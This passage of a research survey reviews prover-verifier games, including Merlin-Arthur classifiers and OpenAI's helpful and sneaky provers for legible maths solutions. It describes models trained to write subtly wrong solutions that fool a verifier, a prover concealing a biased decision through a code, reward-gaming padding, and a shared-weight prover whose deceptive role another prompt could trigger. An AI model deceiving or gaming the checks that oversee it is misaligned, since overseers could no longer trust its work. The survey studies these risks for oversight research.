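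A human designer had thus settled much of the protocol, since the message can affect the verdict only by changing where the verifier looks. The networks still had to learn how to encode a position and what to look for there. The design also doesn't prevent the prover from signalling an answer without pointing to evidence for it. For example, a helpful prover could point to the edge of the image to mean "blue", and the verifier could learn to accept whatever it saw there.

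These are the results for both tasks:

| Task | Training | True claims accepted, both attacks | False claims rejected, retrained prover | False claims rejected, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | Adversarial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Erasure channel | Collaborative | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Adversarial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| FindThePlus | Collaborative | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

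Anil and colleagues call the figures in the last two columns "precision", the share of accepted claims that are true. That can't be right for the baselines, because when half of all claims are true, a verifier that accepts every true claim has a precision of at least 0.5, even if it also accepts every false one. Their table captions also call the measure specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and a specificity of 0 is consistent with a verifier that accepts everything. The difference hardly matters for the 0.99, because with balanced labels and full recall, about 1 false claim in 100 gets through under either definition.

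The FindThePlus figures come from the best of four training runs with different random seeds. Within that run, they come from the checkpoint at which the verifier did best against optimised messages, because its performance fluctuated throughout training. The fluctuation suggests that the players had not settled into an equilibrium. Training several verifiers, attacking them all and keeping the most robust is reasonable, but a score used to select a verifier overstates its robustness. A fair estimate would need new images and preferably a different attack. The results for the other three seeds would also have shown how often training fails.

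### Training aids

Anil and colleagues describe three additions to plain gradient training. They found these made learning faster and more consistent but weren't essential.

One option is to update the verifier several times for each prover update. This helps early in training, when the verifier might otherwise learn to ignore the messages. It also brings training closer to the assumption of a fast verifier in the proof of Theorem 4.

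Another approach is to pretrain the prover to solve the problem itself, so that its first messages already contain features correlated with the correct answer. The verifier can start by relying on these features, and the game then makes them unreliable. In FindThePlus, 100 steps of pretraining brought the prover to about 80% accuracy and sped up the rest of training considerably. Pretraining it until it converged made the results worse. Anil and colleagues connect this with neural collapse, in which a classifier trained for a long time comes to represent all members of a class in nearly the same way. Messages built on such representations might reveal the colour of the plus but not its position, which is the part the verifier can check.

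The third aid gives the prover more updates once the verifier is doing well, which helps to turn a nearly robust verifier into a fully robust one. In FindThePlus, both players began with one update per turn. Whenever the verifier's accuracy had stayed above 75% for 20 turns, the prover got an extra update, up to a maximum of 15. By the end, the prover could be making many more updates than the verifier, whereas Anil and colleagues proved convergence under the reverse condition. FindThePlus is therefore evidence that this kind of training can work outside the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

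### What a failed attack shows

The frozen-verifier test gives stronger evidence about completeness than about soundness. Finding one message that convinces the verifier is enough to show completeness for a true claim, but a failed attack on a false claim doesn't rule out that an untried message would convince it.

If an attack fails on 2,000 randomly chosen false claims, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate for such claims is about 0.15%. That bound doesn't cover a better attack or a different source of claims. It also applies to the average success rate, whereas the soundness error is the verifier's worst case. If the FindThePlus verifier firmly accepts a false proof for even one image in a hundred, its soundness error is 1.

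Gradient-based attacks such as L-BFGS follow the slope of the verifier's score, so they can miss a convincing false proof when the slope is uninformative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to this effect. New attacks designed to get around it broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Anil and colleagues avoid one cause of flat slopes by maximising the verifier's raw score instead of its probability, which barely changes near 0. But their search starts from the prover's own message, so it could still get stuck near one patch of the image when a more convincing one lies elsewhere.

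On FindThePlus, a nearly exhaustive search looks feasible. The message affects the score only through four viewing positions, and because the classifier is linear, each head adds a separate amount to the score. If the message can steer the heads independently, an attacker could try a fine grid of positions for each head and combine the best ones. If this attack failed, that would be close to a proof that the verifier is sound on that image. No similar search is feasible when the message is a page of text.

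The result of further prover training depends on how much training the attacker gets. Attacks on KataGo, a Go program stronger than human players, illustrate this. Its developers trained it on the kind of position that a hostile program had been using to beat it, and it gradually became immune to that opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the opponent then trained for a further 1,155 V100 GPU-days and won 47% of 400 games against a hardened version. KataGo's developers continued the defensive training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new opponent that beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games. The new opponent used a different strategy, which worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead. Five hundred gradient steps is a modest test by comparison, even allowing for the much smaller networks in FindThePlus.

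The Go results also suggest that the computation an attack requires is a better measure than whether it succeeds. Attacking the hardened network took more computation for each percentage point of wins than attacking the original, so the defence had made exploits harder to achieve without eliminating them. Kirchner and colleagues measure their language-model verifiers in this way, by counting the training steps a new sneaky prover needs to find an exploit. They call their own set of attacks "far from complete", and a rising count shows only that those attacks require more training.

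## Merlin-Arthur classifiers: a verifier that sees only selected features

The equilibrium theorems for the single-message game require an error-free checker and players at equilibrium, and training may not produce either. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from a trained verifier's error rates on test data. A prover selects a small part of the input, such as a few dozen pixels, and the verifier, called Arthur, has to classify the input from that part alone.

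The two provers are Merlin, who picks the part of the input that best supports the correct class, and Morgana, who picks the part most likely to make Arthur name the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the part, and it may answer "don't know". Neither prover can invent evidence, because every message is part of the input. The part Merlin picks, which the paper calls a feature, also serves as an explanation of the decision, and the theorem concerns whether that feature is evidence for the class.

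### A code made of sea and sky

Suppose every picture in a collection shows both sea and sky, and half the pictures contain a boat while the other half contain an island. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can agree on a code in which Merlin shows a patch of sea for a boat and a patch of sky for an island. Arthur is then right every time, even though sea and sky appear in all the pictures and so can't distinguish a boat from an island. Merlin's choice of patch reveals the answer, as the giveaway messages do in the erasure task.

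Morgana can exploit the code by showing sky when the picture contains a boat. The three losses determine how much this costs:

- Merlin minimises L<sub>M</sub>, the negative logarithm of the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class after seeing Merlin's feature.
- Morgana maximises L<sub>Mo</sub>, the negative logarithm of the combined probability that Arthur gives to the correct class and "don't know" after seeing Morgana's feature.
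- Arthur minimises (1 − γ)L<sub>M</sub> + γL<sub>Mo</sub>, where γ is the weight on the adversarial case.

If Merlin sticks to the code and Morgana reverses it, Arthur minimizes his loss by giving the code's answer a probability of 1 − γ. With γ at 0.75, that probability is 0.25, Arthur's loss is 0.56 and Merlin's is 1.39. Both losses could be close to zero if Merlin showed the boat's hull or the island's palm trees and Arthur answered "don't know" to sea and sky. Wäldchen and colleagues keep γ above 0.5, so Arthur's best probability for the code's answer in this example is below 0.5.

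### From error rates to information

A feature's precision is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the input Merlin took it from. A patch of sea has a precision of 0.5. If the two classes are equally common, knowing an input's class provides one bit of information. An average precision of P then guarantees that Merlin's features provide at least 1 − H(P) bits about the class on average, where H is the binary entropy, −P log<sub>2</sub> P − (1 − P) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − P). This lower bound is 0.53 bits for a precision of 0.9 and 0.92 bits for 0.99.

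Measuring precision directly requires finding other inputs that contain the same feature, which is rarely possible with detailed images. The theorem bounds precision using two error rates that are easier to measure. ε<sub>c</sub> is how often Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's feature, and ε<sub>s</sub> is how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. Each is the rate for the class where it is higher. Unlike the errors in the classical definition, these rates are averages over the inputs in a class, and ε<sub>s</sub> is measured against one particular Morgana.

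The argument considers all the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur that a picture shows a boat. If ε<sub>c</sub> is small, nearly every boat picture contains at least one of them. If ε<sub>s</sub> is small, few island pictures do, since Morgana could have used any that were there. The set of features as a whole therefore separates boats from islands. Getting from the whole set to a single feature requires κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, and replacing a perfect Morgana with a real one requires α, its success rate relative to Merlin's. With B as the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, the result is

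P ≥ 1 − ε<sub>c</sub> − (κ/α)ε<sub>s</sub> / [1 − ε<sub>c</sub> + (κ/α)ε<sub>s</sub>/B].

The table applies this to two classes of equal size, with ε<sub>c</sub> at 5% and ε<sub>s</sub> at 1%.

| κ | α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0 |

The bound holds for any snapshot of the three networks, however poorly training has converged, which is its main advantage over the equilibrium theorems. Its weakness is that the same two error rates can give a strong guarantee or none, depending on κ and α.

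The error rates are also estimated from a finite test set. With the paper's correction for this, 1,000 test inputs add 4.7 percentage points to each error rate at 95% confidence. If κ/α is 10, the guaranteed precision is then only 0.62, even with no test errors, although a statistical bound designed for rare errors would give a higher guarantee.

### Fish, fruit and asymmetric feature correlation

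Wäldchen and colleagues built a dataset of 14 pictures to show what κ measures. Class A has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. Class B has six pictures with one fruit each and one picture with six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so every feature has a precision of 0.5.

Merlin and Arthur can still use fish to signal A and fruit to signal B. This fails only on the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can mislead Arthur, so both errors are 1 in 7. With 100 fish and 100 fruits instead of six of each, both errors fall to 1 in 101, but the features remain uninformative.

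The trick works because the fish are spread over many pictures in A but packed into one picture in B. Among the pictures that contain fish, a given fish appears in one sixth of those in A and all of those in B, so κ, the ratio between these shares, is 6. In general, κ is found by taking the highest ratio among the features in each input, averaging these ratios over the inputs of one class, and then taking the highest average over all sets of features and both classes.

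Nobody can calculate κ for a realistic dataset. It can't exceed the number of features in one input, which is roughly the number of pixels if the features are rectangles of a fixed size, and grows exponentially with the number of pixels if any set of pixels can be a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that when a dataset has a high κ, finding the features that exploit it is computationally hard for Merlin, and they cite a follow-up by Wäldchen (2023), *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, as evidence. A general hardness result would not protect every dataset, though, since the code for fish and fruit is very easy to find.

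### When Morgana is the weaker searcher

α is the lower of two ratios, one for each class. The first is Morgana's success rate at getting Arthur to say "boat" on island pictures that contain a feature Merlin uses to convince Arthur that a picture shows a boat, divided by Merlin's success rate on boat pictures that contain such a feature. The second is the same ratio with the classes reversed. Morgana only has to find the deceptions that Merlin's own features make available.

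Even so, α can be close to zero while both measured errors are zero. In another constructed example, each picture in the first class has only a few non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed total, say 5, 8 and 14 for a total of 27. Each has a partner in the second class that contains the same three pixels among many others. Merlin shows the three pixels for the first class and any four non-zero pixels for the second. Arthur accepts three pixels adding up to 27 as proof of the first class and four non-zero pixels as proof of the second.

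Arthur is always right, but the three pixels also appear in the partner picture. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find them there, which means solving the subset-sum problem. Merlin doesn't have to search, because its picture contains only those three pixels.

For small tabular datasets, Morgana can try every possible selection of features. The UCI Census Income dataset describes people by 14 attributes, and there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. Exhaustive search removes the uncertainty about α but not about κ. For larger inputs, Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably high if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. They suggest that an auditor could use its own Morgana to test a company's hiring classifier, but acknowledge that the result would depend on whether the auditor's search was as powerful as the company's.

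### What Arthur may see and say

Soundness is possible here only because Arthur can abstain. Every picture in the boat example contains sky, so Morgana can always show Arthur sky. If Arthur had to name a class when shown sky, it would misclassify either all the boats or all the islands. "Don't know" serves the same purpose as rejection in an ordinary interactive proof, where rejection means only that the verifier has seen no convincing evidence. Arthur in effect runs two proof systems, one for each class.

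The option to abstain also makes soundness easy to achieve. An Arthur that always abstains can't be fooled, but its completeness error is 1, so a soundness figure means little without the completeness figure.

Restricting Arthur to the selected feature matters just as much. If Arthur could see the whole picture, it might recognise the boat unaided, and the feature would not have to be informative. Arthur must also judge each feature separately. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's features together, as in a debate, and always finds the right class even though no single feature is informative.

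These restrictions suit claims that the verifier can check from a small part of the input. For example, part of a hull can be enough to show that a picture contains a boat, but the verifier can rarely tell whether a whole program is correct from a few lines of its code.

### Hiding a biased decision

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Merlin could conceal the real basis of a decision. They used the census data to train a classifier to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one attribute per person. They removed marital status and relationship, which nearly reveal a person's sex, and added a penalty β to Merlin's loss for showing the attribute "sex".

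| γ | β | What Merlin shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Arthur discriminates openly |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Arthur discriminates through a code, which Morgana could exploit |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | Arthur discriminates openly, despite the penalty |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other attributes | Completeness falls to 0.45 |

Wäldchen and colleagues conclude from the last row that the discrimination has ended, because a completeness of 0.45 is close to chance. But completeness counts "don't know" as a failure, so an Arthur that identified 45% of people correctly and abstained on the rest would still be discriminating. With marital status and relationship put back, completeness under the heavy penalty was 71%, mostly because Merlin used the relationship attribute. The theorem allows this, since that attribute is informative about sex.

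For comparison, they applied six standard explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, to ordinary networks that saw all the attributes, including sex. For each method, they trained a network to predict sex while keeping the method from highlighting that attribute. The networks were about 98% accurate, compared with 75% for one that had no access to the attribute, and none of the methods highlighted it strongly. An ordinary network can therefore use one attribute while the explanation points to another, whereas Arthur can use only the attribute that Merlin shows.

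### Handwritten digits

MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is simple enough that the same small group of pixels recurs in several images, so Wäldchen and colleagues could estimate precision directly. They first trained Merlin and Arthur on five digits without Morgana. Arthur's error rate stayed low even when the selected pixels carried little information about the digit, because he and Merlin were using a code, as in the sea-and-sky example. Adding Morgana removed the code, and Arthur's error rate rose when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

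They then compared measured precision with the theorem's bound for two pairs of digits, 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. The provers were either trained networks or optimisers that searched each image afresh. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels and fell well below it when Merlin could show few, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. Over ten training runs, the measured precision never fell below the bound.

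Since κ and α are unknown, this comparison depended on the assumption that both are moderate. The result supports that assumption for two pairs of digits. In one version, Merlin was a network and Morgana was an optimiser working directly on the test images, much as Anil and colleagues optimised messages directly against their frozen verifiers. The bound was looser in this version because Morgana had the advantage.

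### From pixels to concepts

Hammond and Adam-Day place this game in the complexity class MA, above the single-message game's NP, but they observed in 2024 that it had been tried only on very simple problems. Members of the original group have since applied it to larger ones. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) first converts each image into a list of scores for concepts such as objects and materials. For photographs, the scores come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 concepts, and Arthur classifies the image from the scores for those concepts.

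The table gives percentages, with completeness before soundness. ResNet-50 is an ordinary image classifier.

| Dataset | Pixels | Concepts | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3, 96.3 | 83.3, 99.99 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-1k | 35.1, 99.7 | 67.0, 99.9 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic | 42.6, 97.7 | 75.4, 97.9 | 65.8 |

The pixel version looks sound but is nearly useless, so soundness alone can be a misleading measure. Using concepts instead of pixels helps a great deal, but some of the gain probably comes from CLIP's training rather than the game, since a plain nonlinear classifier using CLIP-based concepts reached 79.3% on CIFAR-100 without any provers.

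Arthur also has to trust the network that produces the scores. That network sees the whole image, so a score for "mug" may reflect the kitchen around the mug. The guarantee covers only the step from scores to class.

In any case, the theorem guarantees no information about the class on these datasets. Turan and colleagues restate it for one class against all the others. With 100 equally common classes, always answering "not this one" is right 99% of the time, so the theorem guarantees information only if the precision it guarantees exceeds 99%. On CIFAR-100, Arthur misses about one in six members of a class, which keeps the guaranteed precision for a typical class below 84% whatever κ and α are. Turan and colleagues say that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theory as the motivation for their measurements.

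Even a valid guarantee would cover only the data at hand. In CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, an irrelevant detail such as a cube's colour correlates with a class in the training data but not in the test data. When every training scene had such a shortcut, the concept version's accuracy fell by 5.2 points in the test, compared with 3.7 for a nonlinear classifier trained without provers. When 1% of the training scenes lacked the shortcut, the drops were 2.3 and 4.3 points, respectively. Morgana can penalise a feature that also appears in the wrong class only if the training data include such examples.

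## Language-model provers, helpful and sneaky, and the accuracy they lose

Morgana can mislead Arthur only by pointing to something that really is in the picture, but a language model can write a page of working in which every line looks sensible and one is false. The verifier has to notice the false line. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI built a prover-verifier game for this case. Their prover solves grade-school maths word problems, and a much smaller language model scores the solutions.

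They wanted solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow them well enough to spot any error. Rewarding a model only for correct answers makes its solutions less legible. When they tried this, the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible, though its final answers were still correct. They hoped that solutions a small model can check would also be easier for people to check.

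### What the verifier judges

In the single-message game of 2021, the input determines whether the claim is true, and the prover argues for "yes" either way. In the language-model game, the prover makes the claim as well as arguing for it. Each problem has one right answer, and the verifier judges whether a given solution reaches it. The prover can therefore make a false claim on any problem by ending its solution with a wrong number.

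OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work for general readers, gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The helpful prover works out 3 × 3 = 9 and then 9 × 5 = 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 follows the same steps but miscalculates 9 × 5 as 36. By round 3, the sneaky solution's arithmetic is right, but it misreads the problem. It makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya and gets 75 for the father's age.

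A computer algebra program labels each solution only by whether its final answer matches the known one. A solution can therefore count as correct because two errors cancel out, or as incorrect because of a slip in the last line of an otherwise sound argument.

### One round of the game

Kirchner and colleagues enlarged their dataset with about 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. They gave half the problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two never trained on the same problem. Both started from models that had already had some light training on written maths. One round goes like this:

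1. **Collect solutions.** The starting prover and the provers from all earlier rounds solve the verifier's problems. Each contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. **Train a verifier.** A fresh copy of the small model learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. If d is the correct solution's score minus the incorrect one's, the loss on the pair is −ln σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. That comes to 0.13 when d is 2 and 2.13 when d is −2. A small extra penalty keeps the scores centred on zero.
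3. **Train a prover.** A fresh copy of the large model solves the other half of the problems. Its prompt assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to its role and the verifier's score.
4. **Stop and repeat.** In the main run, the round ended when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then join the pool for the next verifier.

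The verifier gets the same amount of training in every round, and only the mixture of solutions changes. A trick that worked in one round appears in the next verifier's training data, correctly labelled, so the sneaky prover has to find a different one.

The reward in step 3 depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1. A solution above the average gets the difference as its reward if it suits the role, and the negative of the difference if it doesn't. The table shows the rewards for four possible solutions.

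| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover earns less for the correct but unconvincing solution in the third row than for the incorrect but fairly convincing one in the second. The equilibrium theorem requires the opposite order. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately departed from it to prioritize persuasiveness, because this worked better in practice.

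They also tried a reward that fits the theorem, equal to the verifier's score if the solution suits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −2 otherwise. With this reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong solutions but was slow to make them convincing, and later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool.

They attribute this to the two roles drifting into different writing styles, which let the verifier score well by recognising which role had written a solution, without checking the maths. A similar "tell" appeared in the 2021 experiments. To test this explanation, they trained a very small model to guess the role from the text. Under the reward they preferred, this model could separate the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but was close to chance throughout the last. Under the reward that fits the theorem, the roles stayed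 easy to tell apart.

### Soundness against one family of models

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness more narrowly than complexity theorists do. The verifier has to reject incorrect solutions from any prover in the helpful prover's model family, meaning models of a certain size and architecture trained with certain algorithms. They argue that a verifier only needs to withstand the kind of model whose answers people will ask for. The definition doesn't cover larger models or models trained in other ways.

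Their theorem assumes that the family contains every deterministic function from problems to solutions. Restricting provers to the family then excludes nothing, so the theorem doesn't prove soundness of this limited kind. The proof needs the assumption because, if the verifier would accept some false solution, the sneaky prover must be able to switch to it on that one problem without changing its other answers. A network of fixed size may not be able to make such an isolated change, so for a real model family, a verifier could be at equilibrium and still accept a false solution that some other member of the family would write. Kirchner and colleagues say that their experiments don't exactly match the theorem's assumptions and that they have no guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently.

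### New sneaky provers against a frozen verifier

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. The verifiers may have been improving, but the helpful and sneaky roles also shared one set of weights, so the helpful role may have limited the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers that played only the sneaky role, against frozen verifiers from five rounds. They used three rewards: the original training reward, the reward that fits the theorem, and the verifier's score alone.

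With either of the role-based rewards, an attack counted as a success once 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. When the reward was the score alone, an attack counted as a success once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the opening round when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, but two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4 when it had a thousandth.

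These results rank the verifiers but don't estimate their soundness error. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions score 2 on average, and an attacker's false solutions score 3 on a fifth of the problems and −1 on the rest. The attacker's average is −0.2, so the attack counts as a failure, even though it beat the average for correct solutions on one problem in five. The verifier also learns only to rank solutions, so anyone using it to accept or reject them would have to choose a threshold.

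In a different test, Kirchner and colleagues took up to 2,560 of the helpful prover's solutions to each problem, half of them correct, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. It was correct more often with later pairs of verifier and prover. This is useful evidence about honest mistakes, because a large sample gives the verifier many chances to score a wrong solution too highly, but nobody had optimised those mistakes to deceive it.

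Theory gives a reason to expect trouble from each new prover. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows that a verifier trained on sampled reasoning can be reliable on new samples from the same source, but may not stay reliable once someone edits the reasoning in response to its feedback. A sneaky prover adapts its reasoning in this way. In one of the paper's constructions, a verifier is trained on at most a quarter as many labelled examples as there are candidate checking rules. If it accepts at least half of the valid reasoning, it is unsound with probability at least one third. Retraining the verifier each round broadens the source it has learned from, but the next prover then searches for reasoning outside that source.

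Asking a model to deceive is a weaker test than training it to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tells Claude Sonnet 4.6 to argue for a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs. This rose to 9.1% when the prompt also told the prover that its opponent was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper warns that these rates cover two scripted strategies and not every adaptive prover. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, continued reinforcement learning in their early rounds until the false solutions scored as well as the true ones.

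### How much weaker the verifier can be

The game worked only for some gaps in size between the two models.

| Verifier's pretraining compute, relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the provers were weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved and the sneaky one found exploits harder to come by |
| Equal | The provers were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust |

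With the smallest verifier, a prover answering the question about Shawna's father padded its solution with phrases about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. The verifier evidently rewarded solutions for looking like explanations.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all, and that the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier as large as itself. They can't rule out poor settings as the cause, because they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for only one verifier size, a thousandth of the prover's. If the lower limit is real, it matters more than the upper one, because a developer can always pick a smaller verifier, but people who have to check a very capable model can't choose how much less capable they are.

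### Forty-five seconds per solution

In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. They saw balanced numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model, the helpful prover after each round, and the 3,000- and 7,000-step checkpoints of the model trained only for correctness. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, Kirchner and colleagues had 15,983 judgements.

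Training the model for correctness alone made people slower and less accurate at checking its solutions. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions as on the less optimised ones. The effect was worst on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the training rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and were correct much more often.

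Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the same changes helped both people and a model a thousandth of the prover's size, and this is their most interesting result. The 45-second time limit probably makes the contrast larger, though. The model trained for correctness wrote longer and longer solutions, and a long solution is hard to judge that quickly even if every line is clear. A test without a time limit would show how much of the difference was due to length.

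The incorrect solutions in this test were also the helpful prover's own mistakes, so they provide little evidence about whether people can catch a model that is trying to fool them. The evidence on that comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute to judge each sneaky solution. Their accuracy was fairly high but fell as the rounds went on, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the sneaky prover became harder for humans to catch. But the ten saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, though practice would have tended to raise accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

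The same pilot provides the only human evidence on whether the game needs a sneaky role. In a variant without roles, the prover maximised the verifier's score until its answers deteriorated, and the next verifier learned from the results. Verifiers became harder to exploit, though not by every attack, and people's accuracy did not change significantly.

### A model trained to deceive

Each round produces a model that writes wrong solutions designed to be believed. In the early rounds, these solutions were often absurd. One solution to a problem about selling lemonade discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculates about the seller's relatives. In later rounds, the flaws were smaller and better hidden. When GPT-4 graded the solutions piece by piece, the average piece became more valid over the rounds, but the worst piece in each solution still scored very low, so a strong model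 could still find the flaw even though more of the reasoning around it was sound.

Kirchner and colleagues treat the sneaky prover mainly as a resource, and suggest using it to produce flawed work for training critique models, which write out what is wrong with an answer. OpenAI lists it as one of three useful products of the game, along with the verifier and the helpful prover. Similarly, *SPC* (2025) trains a "sneaky generator", built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to replace a correct step in a solution with a wrong one. A critic then tries to spot the wrong step.

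Final answers can't show whether a single step is wrong, so *SPC* tests each replacement step by having a language model finish the solution repeatedly from both the original step and the replacement. The pair goes into the game only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the replacement never does. This test supplies the labels for individual steps that Kirchner and colleagues lacked, but it also discards any flaw that the model sometimes recovers from, which may include some of the subtler ones.

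The helpful and sneaky provers are one network with two prompts. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid, and tells the model not to point it out. Anyone who deployed the helpful prover as trained would therefore be deploying a model that has also been trained to deceive, and a different prompt might trigger that behaviour. Hammond and Adam-Day's worry that such games could teach a model to mislead people applies here. Using a separate network for the sneaky role would avoid this, and the attack experiments show that such a prover can be trained on its own. But the shared weights may also help keep the two roles' styles alike, which the game seems to depend on.

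### The legibility tax

The helpful prover got fewer problems right than the model trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with about 80% according to Kim and Lee. OpenAI says the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone, which would put the starting model at around 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

The name follows Jan Leike's 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which defines a performance tax as the capability a model loses when developers make it better aligned. Leike, one of Kirchner's co-authors, proposes measuring it by the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance. If the model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. He thinks even a 10% tax might be too high in a competitive market, but that ten or even a hundred times the computation could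 perhaps be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research.

Nobody has reported the legibility tax in these units, but we can estimate it roughly. If two attempts at a problem succeeded independently, and the verifier always picked a correct one if there was one, a prover with 60% accuracy would reach 84%, so a tax of 100% would be more than enough to recover the lost accuracy. In practice the attempts aren't independent. For around a third of the problems, 128 samples from the prover were either all correct or all incorrect, and extra attempts wouldn't help with problems it always gets wrong.

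The most obvious cause of the accuracy loss is that the prover reasons in the same text that the verifier checks, so rewarding text that a small verifier scores highly also restricts how the prover can reason. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this and say that their measured trade-off may therefore be too pessimistic.

The training procedure also contributes to the loss of accuracy. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shares weights with a sneaky prover that is being trained to give wrong solutions. Each round restarts from the original weights and may stop as soon as the sneaky prover catches up, while the model trained for correctness could continue for thousands of steps. The reward gives −1 to a correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average, so the helpful prover can be penalized for using a method that is right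 but hard for a small model to follow.

How much accuracy the helpful prover loses also depends on the model it is compared with. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, and that they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. If the model from that earlier stage were 60% accurate and as easy to read as the helpful prover, the game would have gained nothing over stopping early. Plotting human accuracy against model accuracy at many stages of both kinds of training would show whether this is the case.

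Two papers from 2026 suggest that the tension also exists outside this game. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* compares 12 models by how useful their reasoning is to weaker ones. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th for usefulness, while models with accuracies of 58% and 51% ranked high. This is only a correlation across models that differ in many ways.

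Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a training experiment in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. They cut off a model's reasoning partway through, had other models (the listeners) finish it, and rewarded the first model when the listeners reached its answer. There was no adversary, and the listeners were about as large as the first model, so the experiment tests whether others can follow the reasoning, not whether they can catch a lie. The table gives accuracy averaged over four sets of reasoning problems.

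| Training | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 51.5 |
| Reward for reasoning that others can follow | 48.1 | 49.3 |
| One reward for both aims | 49.8 | 50.6 |
| Separate training for each aim | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Reward for correctness only | 54.0 | 54.6 |

Combining the two aims in one reward left both models less accurate than before training. Sivakumaran and colleagues did better by training for followable reasoning first and then adjusting only the final answers. Their models were 1.0 and 1.6 points less accurate than with training for correctness alone. This supports the idea that much of the accuracy loss comes from making one reward serve two purposes, although the differences here were far smaller than the 20 points in OpenAI's game.

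### A solver and a translator

As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues had proposed letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. They also saw a safety benefit, because pressure on a model's private reasoning might teach it to hide its intentions there. Kim and Lee built this version in 2026 and called it a decoupled prover-verifier game.

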